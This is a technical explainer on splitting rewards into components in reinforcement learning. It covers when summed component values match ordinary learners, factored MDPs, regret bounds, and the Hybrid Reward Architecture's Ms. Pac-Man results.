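Romoff and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the value estimates of parts trained by TD(λ) with linear features add up to an ordinary learner's estimate after every update. TD(λ) mixes targets that reach different numbers of steps ahead, and λ controls how much the longer ones count. The parts must share a learning rate, their initial parameters must add up to the ordinary learner's, and λ times the discount must be the same for every part. The last condition always holds for one-step updates, because λ is then 0.

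They tested the prediction on a ring of five states, where the agent moves on with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays put, and two neighboring states give rewards of 1 and −1. When every part used the same number of real rewards before bootstrapping, the split learner's error exactly matched the ordinary learner's. When the short-horizon parts used fewer, the error was about the same or significantly lower at every discount they tried, and the improvement tended to grow with the discount. Using fewer real rewards makes the target less noisy, but it also makes the target rely more on estimates that may be wrong.

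They also tested the method on nine Atari games with PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy alongside a value estimate. One version followed the theorem's condition on λ. With linear features and plain updates, this would have left the value estimates unchanged, but with a neural network the average score rose from 21,038 to 29,074 in Hero and fell from 7,366 to 396 in Zaxxon. A control network with the same number of outputs, summed before computing the error, scored 23,511 in Hero and 7,006 in Zaxxon, so the extra outputs alone do not account for either change. The clearest gains were in games that give more than 12 rewards per 100 steps, and the losses were in the two games that give about one. Changing the shortest horizon brought the scores in those two games back up to the level of ordinary PPO.

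Romoff and colleagues call the equivalence "the exception rather than the rule". They attribute many of their gains to being able to set parameters separately for each part, not necessarily to the split itself. *Composite Q-learning* (2019) extends the method to off-policy Q-learning, which learns from actions that another policy chose. It uses one-step targets because multi-step targets are hard to apply off-policy.

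### What breaks the equivalence

We can see how easily the match fails by repeating the robot's single update and changing one setting for the energy component each time. Delivery stays at 4.7.

| Change to the energy component | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.175 | 2.525 |
| Learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | −2.035 | 2.665 |
| Discount of 0.5 instead of 0.9 | −1.875 | 2.825 |
| Local bootstrapping | −1.5 | 3.2 |

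Giving each component its own learning rate can help when some components are noisier than others, because the agent can take large steps on the steady components and average the noisy ones over more experience. It can also hurt, because the total is no longer the ordinary Q-learning estimate and the usual convergence proof does not cover it. Many agents have separate rates unintentionally. Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, adjusts the step for each parameter according to the recent size of its gradients, so components with different errors learn at different effective rates. Juozapaitis and colleagues used Adam even for their linear networks in Cliffworld, so the exact equivalence with ordinary Q-learning does not apply to those networks.

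A component can also have its own eligibility trace, a record of recent states and actions that lets one update change the value estimates of several of them. In *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, each component's trace depends on how predictable its own part of the state is, so an unpredictable event in one part doesn't have to slow the spread of reward information in another.

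In tabular learning, multiplying a component's rewards by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the learned total utility unchanged, provided the component's starting values are also multiplied by ten. In a network that minimises the sum of the components' squared errors, the same change makes that component's squared errors a hundred times larger, so they may dominate the training of any shared layers. Rescaling therefore helps or hurts depending on whether it makes the components' errors more or less similar in size.

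**Discount.** A lower discount for one component makes its value easier to learn, but it also changes the problem. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with two actions, work and play. Play gives 0.5 on a component with a discount of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 on a component with a discount of 0.9. Adding the two values gives these totals:

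| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Global bootstrapping does not help because the agent's action has no effect on the next state, so the agent still chooses between 0.5 for playing and 0.3 for working at every step. Pitis proves that when objectives may have different discounts, no combined preference can satisfy a standard set of axioms that includes consistency over time. The problem goes away if the discounts are equal or if the reward can depend on the agent's earlier actions. Splitting by horizon also avoids the problem, because the parts still add up to the value at a single discount.

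A component that ignores irrelevant variables can learn from many more relevant examples, but it can go wrong if it leaves out something that affects its own future. In Pac-Boy, dividing the features mattered even though the agent's inputs stayed the same. The linear Q-learning baseline of Laroche and colleagues received all the component states together as 17,252 features, so it could represent any total value that the split agent could. But when the agent ate a fruit, the baseline's single error changed the parameters of every active component, including those for fruits it had not eaten. The split agent credited the reward only to the component for that fruit, and with global bootstrapping it did much better than the baseline.

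**Shared network layers.** Suppose the delivery estimate is 3 too low and the energy estimate is 3 too high. The composite error is 0, so an ordinary agent changes nothing. In a table, the split agent raises one estimate and lowers the other by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. In a network with shared layers, each correction also changes the features that the other component uses, so the corrections need not cancel and can alter the estimates for other states. The extra information in the separate errors may help the network learn better features, but splitting can hurt if the components' corrections to the shared layers conflict. MacGlashan and colleagues found that splitting sometimes helped and sometimes hurt in simulated walking robots.

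**Local bootstrapping** changes the target, as the last row of the table above shows. The overestimate can trap the agent in an attractor, but the target can also be much simpler to learn.

### An easier target for a worse policy

In a 5 × 5 fruit-grid test, Laroche and colleagues trained a network directly on the correct values of 1,000 states for 500 passes, so the agent did not have to explore or bootstrap. The network took 50 input bits, 25 for the fruits' positions and 25 for the agent's, followed by layers of 100 and 50 units.

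They compared four targets. The last column gives each one for an example agent with a discount of 0.9, one fruit a step to its left, and another two steps to its right.

| Target | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | minus the fewest moves needed to eat every fruit | −4 |
| Optimal return | the highest discounted return the agent can get | 1.56 |
| Local, summed | each fruit's value if the agent went straight to it, added up | 1.71 |
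| Local, vector | the same values, with a separate output for each cell | 0.9 and 0.81, and 0 for the other 23 cells |

The optimal return and the summed local target are both single numbers, but they differ in what the network has to work out:

$$\max_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,D_i(\sigma)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,d_i}$$

Here $k$ is the number of fruits left, $D_i(\sigma)$ is the number of moves the agent needs to reach the $i$-th fruit if it visits them in the order $\sigma$, and $d_i$ is its current distance from fruit $i$. With five fruits, the optimal return depends on the best of 120 visiting orders, while the local target depends on five distances.

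Like the optimal return, the travelling salesman target gave a much better policy than the local target when the values were perfect, and a worse one when the network had to learn them. It was the hardest target to learn, followed by the optimal return, the summed local target and the vector local target.

With only one output, the network found the summed local target easier to learn than the optimal return. Part of the gain therefore comes from changing the target and would remain even if the network never saw the components, though an engineer would still need to know them to calculate that target. The vector target has the same total as the summed one, so its additional advantage must come from its more detailed labels. The size of the problem makes this plausible. There are 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of agent and fruit positions, so 1,000 states with five fruits each would show every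 combination about eight times on average. By contrast, there are 53,130 ways to place five fruits on the grid, before counting the agent's position, and the optimal return can be different for each.

The experiment doesn't test a vector target made of each fruit's value under the optimal policy. Those values add up to the optimal return and are what global bootstrapping tries to learn. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether separate outputs would also make the values of the best policy easier to learn, or only those of the local rule. The ranking must also depend on the amount of data, because a network with enough examples to learn both targets perfectly would do better with the optimal return. The published comparison covers only 1,000 examples, so it doesn't show how many it would take for the easier target to lose its advantage.

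## When does each component need only part of the state?

A component that uses only a few variables, like the fruit components in Pac-Boy, has fewer values to learn, and the agent can improve each value in every state where those variables have the same values. Whether a component can safely work without the rest of the state depends on how the variables influence each other and how the agent chooses its actions.

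### Factored Markov decision processes

A factored Markov decision process is a decision problem whose state is a list of variables, each of which depends directly on only a few others. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a system administrator managing a ring of computers. Each computer is either working or has failed. At every step the administrator reboots one computer or does nothing, and earns money for each working computer. A computer is much more likely to fail if the one before it in the ring has failed.

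A dependency graph records these influences. It has one node for each variable now and one for each variable at the next step, with an arrow wherever a current variable directly affects a next one. The arrows into computer 3's next state come from computers 2 and 3, which are called its parents. Writing $x_{\text{pa}(i)}$ for the parents of variable $i$, the transition probabilities are a product and the reward is a sum:

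$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \prod_i P_i(x'_i \mid x_{\text{pa}(i)}, a), \qquad R(x,a) = \sum_k R_k(x_{Z_k}, a)$$

The scope $Z_k$ is the set of variables that reward component $k$ depends on. In the ring, each component depends on one computer. Twenty computers have about a million joint states, but 80 probabilities describe how they fail and recover. Each computer needs only four because a reboot always works.

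Guestrin and colleagues warn that a component's value can depend on many state variables even when its reward depends on only a few, and that this can happen in trivial problems.

### Two machines and one operator

Suppose a workshop has two machines with 10 states each. A machine's state is the number of steps left before it stops, from 9 down to 0. The machine earns a reward of 1 at every step unless its state is 0. If an operator services it, its state is 9 at the next step. Otherwise its state falls by one, or stays at 0 if it is already there. Servicing is free and the discount factor is 0.9.

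If each of the two machines has its own operator, both operators can service their machines at every step. A running machine is then worth 10 and a stopped one $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the value of the workshop is exactly the sum of the two machines' values. Two tables of 10 values can therefore replace one table of 100, and with six machines, 60 values replace a million.

Now suppose a single operator can service only one of the two machines per step. The machines still do not affect each other, and each reward component still depends on one machine. By alternating, the operator can keep both running forever, unless both are about to stop at the same time.

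| State of A | State of B | Sum of separate values | True optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 19.1 |
| 0 | 5 | 19 | 19 |
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 18.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 17.1 |

When both machines are in state 1, the operator can service only one in time, and the other earns nothing at the next step, which lowers its value by 0.9. Machine B's value in state 1 is 10 if A is in state 5, but 9.1 if A is also in state 1 and the operator services A first. A table indexed only by B's state has a single entry for both cases.

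No choice of numbers in the two tables would make them sum to the optimal value. If the optimal value were a sum $f(a) + g(b)$, then $V(1,1) + V(5,5)$ would equal $V(1,5) + V(5,1)$, but the first total is 39.1 and the second is 40.

The sum of separate values is wrong in only 4 of the 100 joint states, but the error can affect decisions in other states. If both machines are in state 2, the operator can service one of them or rest. Resting leads to the low-value state (1, 1), but the separate values assign 20 to that state and to the alternatives, so an agent using them is indifferent. Resting actually lowers the value by 0.81. If each service carried a small penalty, the agent would prefer to rest, because the best plan for a machine with its own operator is to wait until the last moment to service it.

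### Why an additive reward doesn't give an additive value

We can see where the workshop's value stops being additive by working backwards. With one step left, the value is 1 for each running machine, which is a sum of two functions of one machine each. With two steps left, the operator also has a choice to make:

$$V_2(a,b) = r(a) + r(b) + 0.9 \max_u \left[\, r(a'_u) + r(b'_u) \,\right]$$

Here $a'_u$ and $b'_u$ are the machines' next states after action $u$. In states (5, 5) and (1, 5) the operator can keep both machines running, so the value is $2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8$. In (1, 1) it is $2 + 0.9 = 2.9$. A single choice is enough to break additivity, because the maximum applies to the sum and the best action for A differs from the best action for B. Adding the separate values leaves out this conflict, as local bootstrapping does.

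In the ring of computers, the scopes would grow even if the administrator never did anything. Guestrin and colleagues assume that a working computer keeps working with probability 0.95 if the one before it works and 0.475 if that one has failed. Computer 3's expected reward one step from now therefore depends on the current states of computers 2 and 3. Computer 2's next state depends on computer 1, so computer 3's expected reward two steps from now depends on all three. The probability that computer 3 will be working in two steps is 0.88 if all three are working now and 0.67 if only computer 1 has failed. Each further step ahead adds another computer, until the scope covers the whole ring. Discounting reduces the influence of distant computers but does not eliminate it.

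A policy can also make one component's value depend on another component's state. If the operator looks at both machines before choosing which to service, whether A gets serviced depends on B's state. If the operator tosses a coin instead, each machine has a 50% chance of service regardless of the other's state, so two separate tables give the policy's exact value. Under this policy, a machine in state 1 has a value of 9.18. Two such machines have a total value of 18.35, compared with 19.1 under the optimal policy.

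Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, prove a general version of this result for two agents with their own states, actions and rewards. The value of a fixed policy splits exactly for any two reward functions if and only if the joint transition matrix is a weighted combination of pairs of independent processes, where the weights sum to 1 and some may be negative. The coin-tossing operator satisfies this condition because half the time A is in its serviced process and B in its unserviced one, and half the time the reverse. Similarly, a fruit component in Pac-Boy that bootstraps from the random policy needs only the agent's position to learn its correct random-policy value, because when the agent moves at random, its next position depends only on its current one.

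When the condition fails, Chen and Peng bound the error of the sum at any state and action by

$$\frac{4\gamma E\,(r^A_{\max} + r^B_{\max})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $r^A_{\max}$ and $r^B_{\max}$ are the largest rewards and $E$ is the distance from the transition matrix to the nearest one that splits exactly. The distance is measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. In the workshop the bound is $720E$. Since no value there exceeds 20, the bound is useful only if $E$ is below about 0.03, and an operator who pays close attention to both machines probably exceeds that.

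Chen and Peng have a more encouraging result for large systems run by an index policy, which gives each machine a priority score based only on its own state and has the operators service the machines with the highest scores. They prove that the error of the summed values under such policies grows only with the square root of the number of machines. If the total value grows in proportion to the number of machines, the error becomes a small share of it. Peter Whittle derived such scores in 1988 by adding a penalty for using the operator's time and solving each machine separately. For more general problems with shared constraints, Chen and Peng note that the error from this penalty method can be arbitrarily large.

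An agent can sometimes ignore variables that affect the total value without making worse decisions. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) call this additive irrelevance in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*. If $Q(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s)$, then the best action for $Q_1$ is also best for $Q$, because $Q_2$ is the same for every action. In their example, a taxi driver pays a toll on each trip when traffic is heavy. The expected future tolls may depend on the state of every road in the city, but the driver's choice of passenger does not affect the traffic, so the driver can ignore the tolls when choosing a passenger. The operator's problem is different because each machine's value depends on which machine the operator services.

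### Planning with small functions

Planners usually approximate the exact value with a sum of functions that each depend on only a few state variables, since the exact value is not itself such a sum. The method in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 1999) alternates between a dynamic programming step, which works backwards as in the workshop example, and a projection that replaces the result with a nearby additive function. The projection keeps each function's scope from growing at every step.

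Guestrin and colleagues write the approximate value as $V_w(x) = \sum_j w_j h_j(x)$, where each basis function $h_j$ reads only a few variables. In the ring, $h_j$ could be 1 if computer $j$ is working and 0 if it isn't. One of their two algorithms finds the weights with a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities:

$$\min_w \sum_x \alpha(x) V_w(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_w(x) \ge R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V_w(x') \;\text{ for all } x, a$$

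The constraints ensure that $V_w$ is at least the optimal value in every state, and the minimisation makes it as small as they allow. The positive weights $\alpha(x)$ set how much each state counts. If $V_w$ could be any function, the solution would be the optimal value for any such $\alpha$, but with a limited set of basis functions it can depend on $\alpha$.

In the workshop, suppose we use one basis function for each state of each machine, 20 in all, and weight every joint state equally. The solution is the sum of the separate values in the table above. It is correct in 96 joint states and 0.9 too high in the other four, because lowering those four estimates would raise the estimates for a larger number of other states. The agent is therefore still indifferent between resting and servicing when both machines are in state 2.

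The linear program has one constraint for each state and action, or about 22 million for a ring of 20 computers. Guestrin and colleagues replace all the constraints for an action with a single one, which requires the largest violation over all states to be at most 0. The violation is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few variables, so we can maximize it one variable at a time. Suppose there are four variables and four functions, which depend on the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 4). Only the last two functions depend on $x_4$. For each combination of $x_2$ and $x_3$, we find the value of $x_4$ that maximizes their sum and store that maximum as a new function of $x_2$ and $x_3$. We then eliminate $x_3$ and the remaining variables in the same way. With yes-or-no variables, this takes 23 arithmetic operations instead of 63.

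Guestrin and colleagues turn each elimination step into a few small linear constraints. For a ring of four computers, the resulting linear program is larger than the original, with 89 equalities and 115 inequalities instead of 80 inequalities. But its size grows with the square of the number of computers, while the original grows exponentially. The reduction in size depends on the graph, since eliminating a variable that interacts with many others creates a function of all those others. Their experiments included problems with more than $10^{40}$ states.

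They say that the linear program offers no general guarantee about the quality of the resulting policy. Their second algorithm, approximate policy iteration, does provide an error bound. It repeatedly evaluates a policy and then improves it, choosing the weights that minimise $\beta$, the largest gap between the two sides of the policy's Bellman equation in any state. If it settles on a policy, that policy's value falls short of the optimal one by at most

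$$\frac{2\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount of 0.9, the bound is $18\beta$. The algorithm converged in all of the experiments. The bound can be computed only after the run, because $\beta$ depends on how well the chosen basis functions can fit the policy's value. The method also requires each action to affect only a few variables directly.

These planners need the transition probabilities, rewards and basis functions in advance, as *Factored Value Iteration Converges* (2008) points out. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn at least some of this from experience.

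### What the learning guarantees assume

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) gave an early guarantee for learning in such problems. Its algorithm is given the dependency graph and a good approximate planner but must learn the probabilities. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of probabilities.

In *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) measure learning by regret, the total reward an agent loses over $T$ steps compared with following the optimal policy from the start. Any algorithm designed for all Markov decision processes has regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAT}$ on some problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions. For a problem made of $m$ independent parts, each with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they bound regret by a term of order $mS\sqrt{AT}$.

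For six machines, each with its own operator, the general lower bound is about $8{,}000\sqrt{T}$, since there are a million joint states and 64 joint actions. The factored bound is about $85\sqrt{T}$. Both figures omit constants and logarithms, but those are far too small to explain the difference.

Osband and Van Roy analyse two algorithms. PSRL draws a random model according to how likely each model is given the evidence so far, then follows that model's best policy for one episode. UCRL-Factored uses the most optimistic model that is still plausible. Both require the dependency graph in advance and a planner for factored problems, and exact planning may take exponentially long. The results therefore show that an agent needs much less experience, but not that it needs less computation.

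The definition of a factored reward requires the agent to observe each reward component separately. If the agent saw only the sum, it would have to work out how much each machine contributed. Observing the components separately accounts for a small part of the saving, because the regret bound has separate terms for learning rewards and transitions, and the transition terms are usually larger. In the workshop, one machine's reward function has 10 values to learn, while its transition table has 20 combinations of state and action, each with 10 possible next states.

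*Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives a regret bound for known rewards that drops the terms for learning them and depends only on the transitions. The rewards are often known when an engineer has written the reward function. An agent could then get the full benefit of the dependency graph without observing a reward vector.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) tightens Osband and Van Roy's bounds by a factor of $\sqrt{nH\Gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of state variables, $H$ is the episode length and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of values a variable can take. For six machines with 10 states each and episodes of 100 steps, this factor is about 77.

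Osband and Van Roy's two algorithms learn a model of the environment and plan with it. Their guarantees do not apply to an agent that learns component values directly from partial states, as the Pac-Boy agents did.

### Separate traces for separate variables

Knowing which variable each reward depends on can help even when every component still takes the whole state as input. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* tests this in the Key-to-Door task. On the first of 100 steps, the agent can pick up a key. On the second-to-last step, it can use the key to open a door and reach a treasure that gives a reward of 0.01. In between, four distractor variables switch on or off at random at each step, and each one that is on gives a reward of 0.0025. Rewards are not discounted.

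The distractors make the treasure hard to notice. Their total reward over an episode has a standard deviation of about 0.025, two and a half times the value of the treasure. The agent also has to connect the treasure to an action it took 99 steps earlier.

The method, Chunked-TD, sets λ, the persistence of the eligibility trace, to the probability that a learned model assigned to the state that actually came next. When events are predictable, the trace persists and credit for a reward passes quickly back to much earlier actions. When events are random, the trace fades and the agent relies on its value estimates instead. A model of the whole state must predict four coin flips at every step, so the probability is at most about 1/16 and the trace almost vanishes within a few steps. The component-wise version keeps one trace per reward component and sets its persistence using only the variable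 that determines that reward. The treasure variable is almost perfectly predictable, so its trace lasts from the door back to the key.

The researchers ran each method for 5,000 episodes in 10 independent trials and counted the episodes in which the agent failed to get the treasure. The figures below are for each method's best learning rate.

| Method | Episodes without the treasure (mean ± standard deviation) |
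|---|---|
| One trace per component | 669 ± 17 |
| One trace based on the whole state | 2,285 ± 2,061 |
| Best fixed λ (0) | 1,881 ± 1,950 |
| Fixed λ of 1 | 2,261 ± 582 |

The component-wise result is about as good as possible. The agents took random actions at a rate that fell from 100% to 10% over the first 500 episodes. If the rate fell linearly, an agent that knew the best policy from the first episode would still have missed the treasure about 668 times, by acting at random at the start or at the door.

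The improvement came from giving each component its own trace. Splitting the reward cannot explain it alone, because all the agents learned a separate Q-table for each component and chose actions by their total. When all components share one trace, the split agent makes the same total updates as an agent that learns from the composite reward.

The task suits the method unusually well because each reward depends on exactly one variable, and the researchers specified which one. The method also needs a model that can assign probabilities to next states, and the experiments used only tables of values. Each Q-table had separate entries for all 16 patterns of the distractors, even though the treasure does not depend on them. Removing the distractors from the treasure component's input would have made its table much smaller, but the researchers did not try this.

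## What did splitting the reward contribute in Ms. Pac-Man?

Van Seijen and colleagues had already removed irrelevant inputs from individual components in 2017, first in a small fruit-collecting task and then in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent scored nearly four times as many points as the best earlier learning agent. But it relied on a lot of hand-built knowledge about the game, so we can't tell from the score alone what the split contributed.

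### One network with several heads

The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) uses a neural network that takes the state as input. The reward components share the network's first layers, and each has its own group of outputs, called a head, with one output per action. A last layer with fixed weights adds up the heads' outputs for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

An ordinary deep Q-network can have exactly the same layers. The two agents differ in the error they minimise:

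$$\text{ordinary:}\;\Big(y - \sum_k w_k Q_k(s,a)\Big)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{HRA:}\;\sum_k \big(y_k - Q_k(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $y$ is the target for the composite reward and $y_k$ is the target for component $k$, which uses either local or random-policy bootstrapping. The ordinary agent's error shows only whether its total was too high or too low, while HRA's separate errors show which heads were wrong.

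Van Seijen and colleagues distinguish the performance objective, which defines good behavior, from the training objective, which is the signal the agent learns from. They argue that a reward function can define good behavior correctly and still be a bad training signal. They do not claim that HRA would find the best policy. They accept a good one so that each value the agent learns depends on only a few variables and is easier to learn.

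### The fruit task

The fruit task uses a 10 × 10 grid with 10 possible fruit locations. In each episode, five of these locations, chosen at random, contain fruit, and the agent has to eat it all as quickly as possible within 300 steps. HRA and the deep Q-network had the same architecture, with 110 inputs (100 for the agent's position and 10 for the fruits), a hidden layer of 250 units, and 10 heads of four outputs each. Van Seijen and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

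HRA learned clearly better than the deep Q-network. HRA's best run used random-policy targets and the deep Q-network's best run used optimal targets, so the two agents differed in their targets as well as in the split. But the deep Q-network did even worse with random-policy targets, which gave it the same total to learn as HRA. Using a separate error for each reward component therefore helped even when the total was the same.

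The researchers then gave HRA three kinds of knowledge about the task, one on top of the other:

1. Each head receives only the agent's position and whether its own fruit is still there.
2. The agent knows that a head's value is 0 once its fruit is gone, so the head doesn't have to learn this.
3. Each head learns to predict reaching its location whether or not there is a fruit there, and the agent uses the prediction only when there is one. The head can then learn in every episode, including those where its location is empty.

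These additions brought further large improvements, especially the second. Once a head no longer has to represent the missing fruit, the agent's position is the only input it needs. The researchers could then drop the hidden layer and use tables, with 100 positions × 4 actions × 10 heads = 4,000 entries. An exact table for the composite reward would need about 255,000 entries, one for every combination of position, remaining fruits and action.

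Van Seijen and colleagues also gave the deep Q-network the pruned network from the first step, and the agent learned nothing. They don't diagnose this failure. One possible cause is that no sum of one-fruit functions can represent the value of a route through several fruits, as in the example of two machines with a single operator. This can't be the only cause, because the random-policy value is such a sum and would have been good enough to act on. Training on a single error probably contributed too, as it did for the linear baseline in Pac-Boy. Knowing which inputs each component needs helped only the agent that also had a separate error for each component.

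### How the Ms. Pac-Man agent worked

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating pellets, worth 10 points each, and loses a life when touching one of four ghosts. A power pellet is worth 50 points and turns the ghosts blue for a short time, when the player can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points. Fruits worth between 100 and 5,000 points appear twice per level. Eating all the pellets starts the next level, and the game has four different mazes.

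A preprocessing step finds the objects on the screen, so the agent doesn't learn to interpret the screen itself. This step marks the objects' positions on 11 grids of 40 × 40 cells: one for Ms. Pac-Man, one for each ghost, one for each ghost when it is blue, one for the fruit and one for all the pellets. The agent also receives the direction Ms. Pac-Man is facing.

**Location predictors.** For each place in each maze, the agent keeps a table that predicts how soon Ms. Pac-Man would get there if she moved at random. Such a prediction, about a signal other than the reward, is called a general value function. The agent starts with no tables, adds one whenever it reaches a new place, and ends up with close to 1,800. Each table is small because it covers only Ms. Pac-Man's place and direction, which have about 950 combinations in a maze of about 400 places, while the full game has about $10^{77}$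 states. The learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the target. This works because a given move from a given place almost always has the same result.

The predictions lie between 0 and 1 and fall quickly with distance. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man moves left or right at random in a long corridor, and let $x$ be the prediction for a place one cell away. Half the time she reaches it on the next step, and half the time she ends up two cells away, where the prediction is $x^2$. So $x = \gamma(1 + x^2)/2$, which gives $x \approx 0.87$ at the researchers' discount of 0.99. Each extra cell therefore reduces the prediction by 13%, compared with 1% for an agent that walks straight there. The prediction for a place ten cells away is 0.24 instead of 0.90.

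Every pellet, ghost, blue ghost and fruit has its own head, about 160 per maze according to Microsoft's announcement, *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man*. Each head multiplies the table for its object's current location by a weight: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for an ordinary ghost. If the object isn't on the screen, the head outputs 0. When a ghost moves, its head switches to another table, so the agent always evaluates a ghost as if it will stay where it is.

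**Exploration heads.** Two more heads add values that have nothing to do with points. One adds a random number between 0 and 20 to each action for the first 50 steps, so that games don't all begin in the same way. The other adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried:

$$\kappa \sqrt{\frac{\sqrt[4]{N}}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of actions so far, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the bonus. After 10,000 actions, the bonus is $3.16\kappa$ for an action tried once and $\kappa$ for one tried ten times. The agent adds up the values from all the heads for each of the nine actions and takes the action with the highest total.

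Unlike the agent in the fruit task's main comparison, this agent has no neural network, so its heads share no layers. The game's points don't enter any learning update, because the tables learn only from Ms. Pac-Man's movements and the researchers set the weights by hand. The split determines how the agent combines its predictions about the maze, but no head learns from its own reward component. The Ms. Pac-Man scores are therefore not evidence for the fruit task's finding that separate errors improve learning.

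### The scores

The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. Researchers usually vary the start to stop agents from exploiting this determinism. One method is to do nothing for a random number of steps, but Ms. Pac-Man begins with an inactive period longer than the maximum delay, so every game still starts the same way. Van Seijen and colleagues call this a fixed start. In the other method, the random start, the agent takes over at a random point in a recorded human game.

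The baseline was A3C, which trains a policy and a value estimate while playing several copies of the game in parallel. One version took the ordinary screen as input, and another took the extracted object positions.

| | Fixed start | Random start | Training frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 | about 150 million |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 | |
| Best earlier agents | 6,673 | 2,251 | |
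| A3C, object positions | 2,423 | 589 | 800 million |
| A3C, screen | 2,168 | 626 | 800 million |

HRA beat the human scores with less than a fifth of the baseline's training. Giving A3C object positions barely changed its results. Van Seijen and colleagues take this as proof that the images are not why modern agents struggle with this game, and conclude that the underlying problem is the complexity of the optimal value function.

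The first half of the argument is reasonable, at least for A3C. The second half does not follow from this comparison, because A3C lacked most of what HRA had, including tables for reaching each place in each maze, a preset value for each type of object and exploration heads designed for the game. A3C was also a weak baseline for Ms. Pac-Man. Its published random-start score was 654, compared with 764 for the original deep Q-network and 2,251 for the best earlier agent.

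### Which parts of the agent mattered?

Van Seijen and colleagues added the parts of their agent one at a time and published the learning curves. With only the object heads, the agent did badly because it kept repeating the same bad sequence of moves. When they added random values for the first 50 steps, it improved quickly to about 10,000 points and then got worse because, as in Pac-Boy, it avoided the ghosts too strongly to finish levels. This avoidance grew stronger as the tables became more accurate.

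They rescaled the combined value of the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and changed the ghost weight from −1,000 to −10. To see the effect in the corridor model, suppose the last pellet is three cells to the left and a ghost is 20 cells to the left. The table gives the values after one step left or right. For simplicity, the rescaling divides both pellet values by the larger one.

| | Step left | Step right |
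|---|---|---|
| Pellet, weight 10 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Ghost, weight −1,000 | −67.3 | −50.7 |
| Total | −59.8 | −45.0 |
| Pellet, rescaled | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ghost, weight −10 | −0.67 | −0.51 |
| Total after rescaling | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The agent goes for the pellet only with rescaling; otherwise it runs away from a ghost that is no threat yet and never finishes the level.

But the rescaled agent no longer maximises a weighted sum of the components. Rescaling gives the points the same range whether the maze is full or has one pellet left, so the number of points the agent would give up to avoid a ghost changes from state to state, and no fixed set of weights gives the same decisions. Even before rescaling, the agent's objective differed from the game's score. The game takes away no points for touching a ghost, and a fruit's real value can be half or 25 times the agent's weight of 200.

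The ghost penalty makes up for a loss that the location tables leave out. A player that loses a life misses out on the points it could still have earned, but the tables predict random movement through a maze without ghosts, so they don't include this loss. Van Seijen and colleagues say only that −1,000 proved to be a fair balance. One of the reviewers for NIPS 2017, where the paper was published, asked whether −500 or −2,000 would have worked as well, and the published experiments don't show whether they would.

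Every combination of rescaling and exploration reached more than 10,000 points in training, except those without exploration. So the plain weighted sum, with the ghost penalty, did better than any earlier agent but did not clearly reach the human score. The exploration bonus made learning faster. The discount factor mattered less. The researchers tried 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 separately for the points and the ghosts, and all the settings worked well, although higher values tended to be better for the ghosts. Random-policy tables don't create the attractors that trapped the local agent in Pac-Boy at high discount factors.

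These experiments compare versions of HRA with each other, so they can't show what the split contributed. Two other experiments would have helped. One would give an agent the same location tables as inputs but train it on the composite reward. If it scored about as well as HRA, the tables would explain HRA's performance. The other would train an agent on the separate rewards without any tables, using a shared network with one head per object, as in the fruit task. It would show how well the split works by itself. Van Seijen and colleagues published neither for Ms. Pac-Man. They also left out global bootstrapping, although another reviewer suggested it.

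### The score of 999,990

The paper's highest score, 999,990 points, comes from a separate experiment. Van Seijen and colleagues added a head that records every sequence of actions that completes a level without losing a life. When the agent reaches the same level again, the head gives the recorded actions very high values, so the agent repeats them. The agent reached this score in fewer than 3,000 games, compared with a human record of 266,330. It is the maximum possible score, because the counter goes back to 0 at a million.

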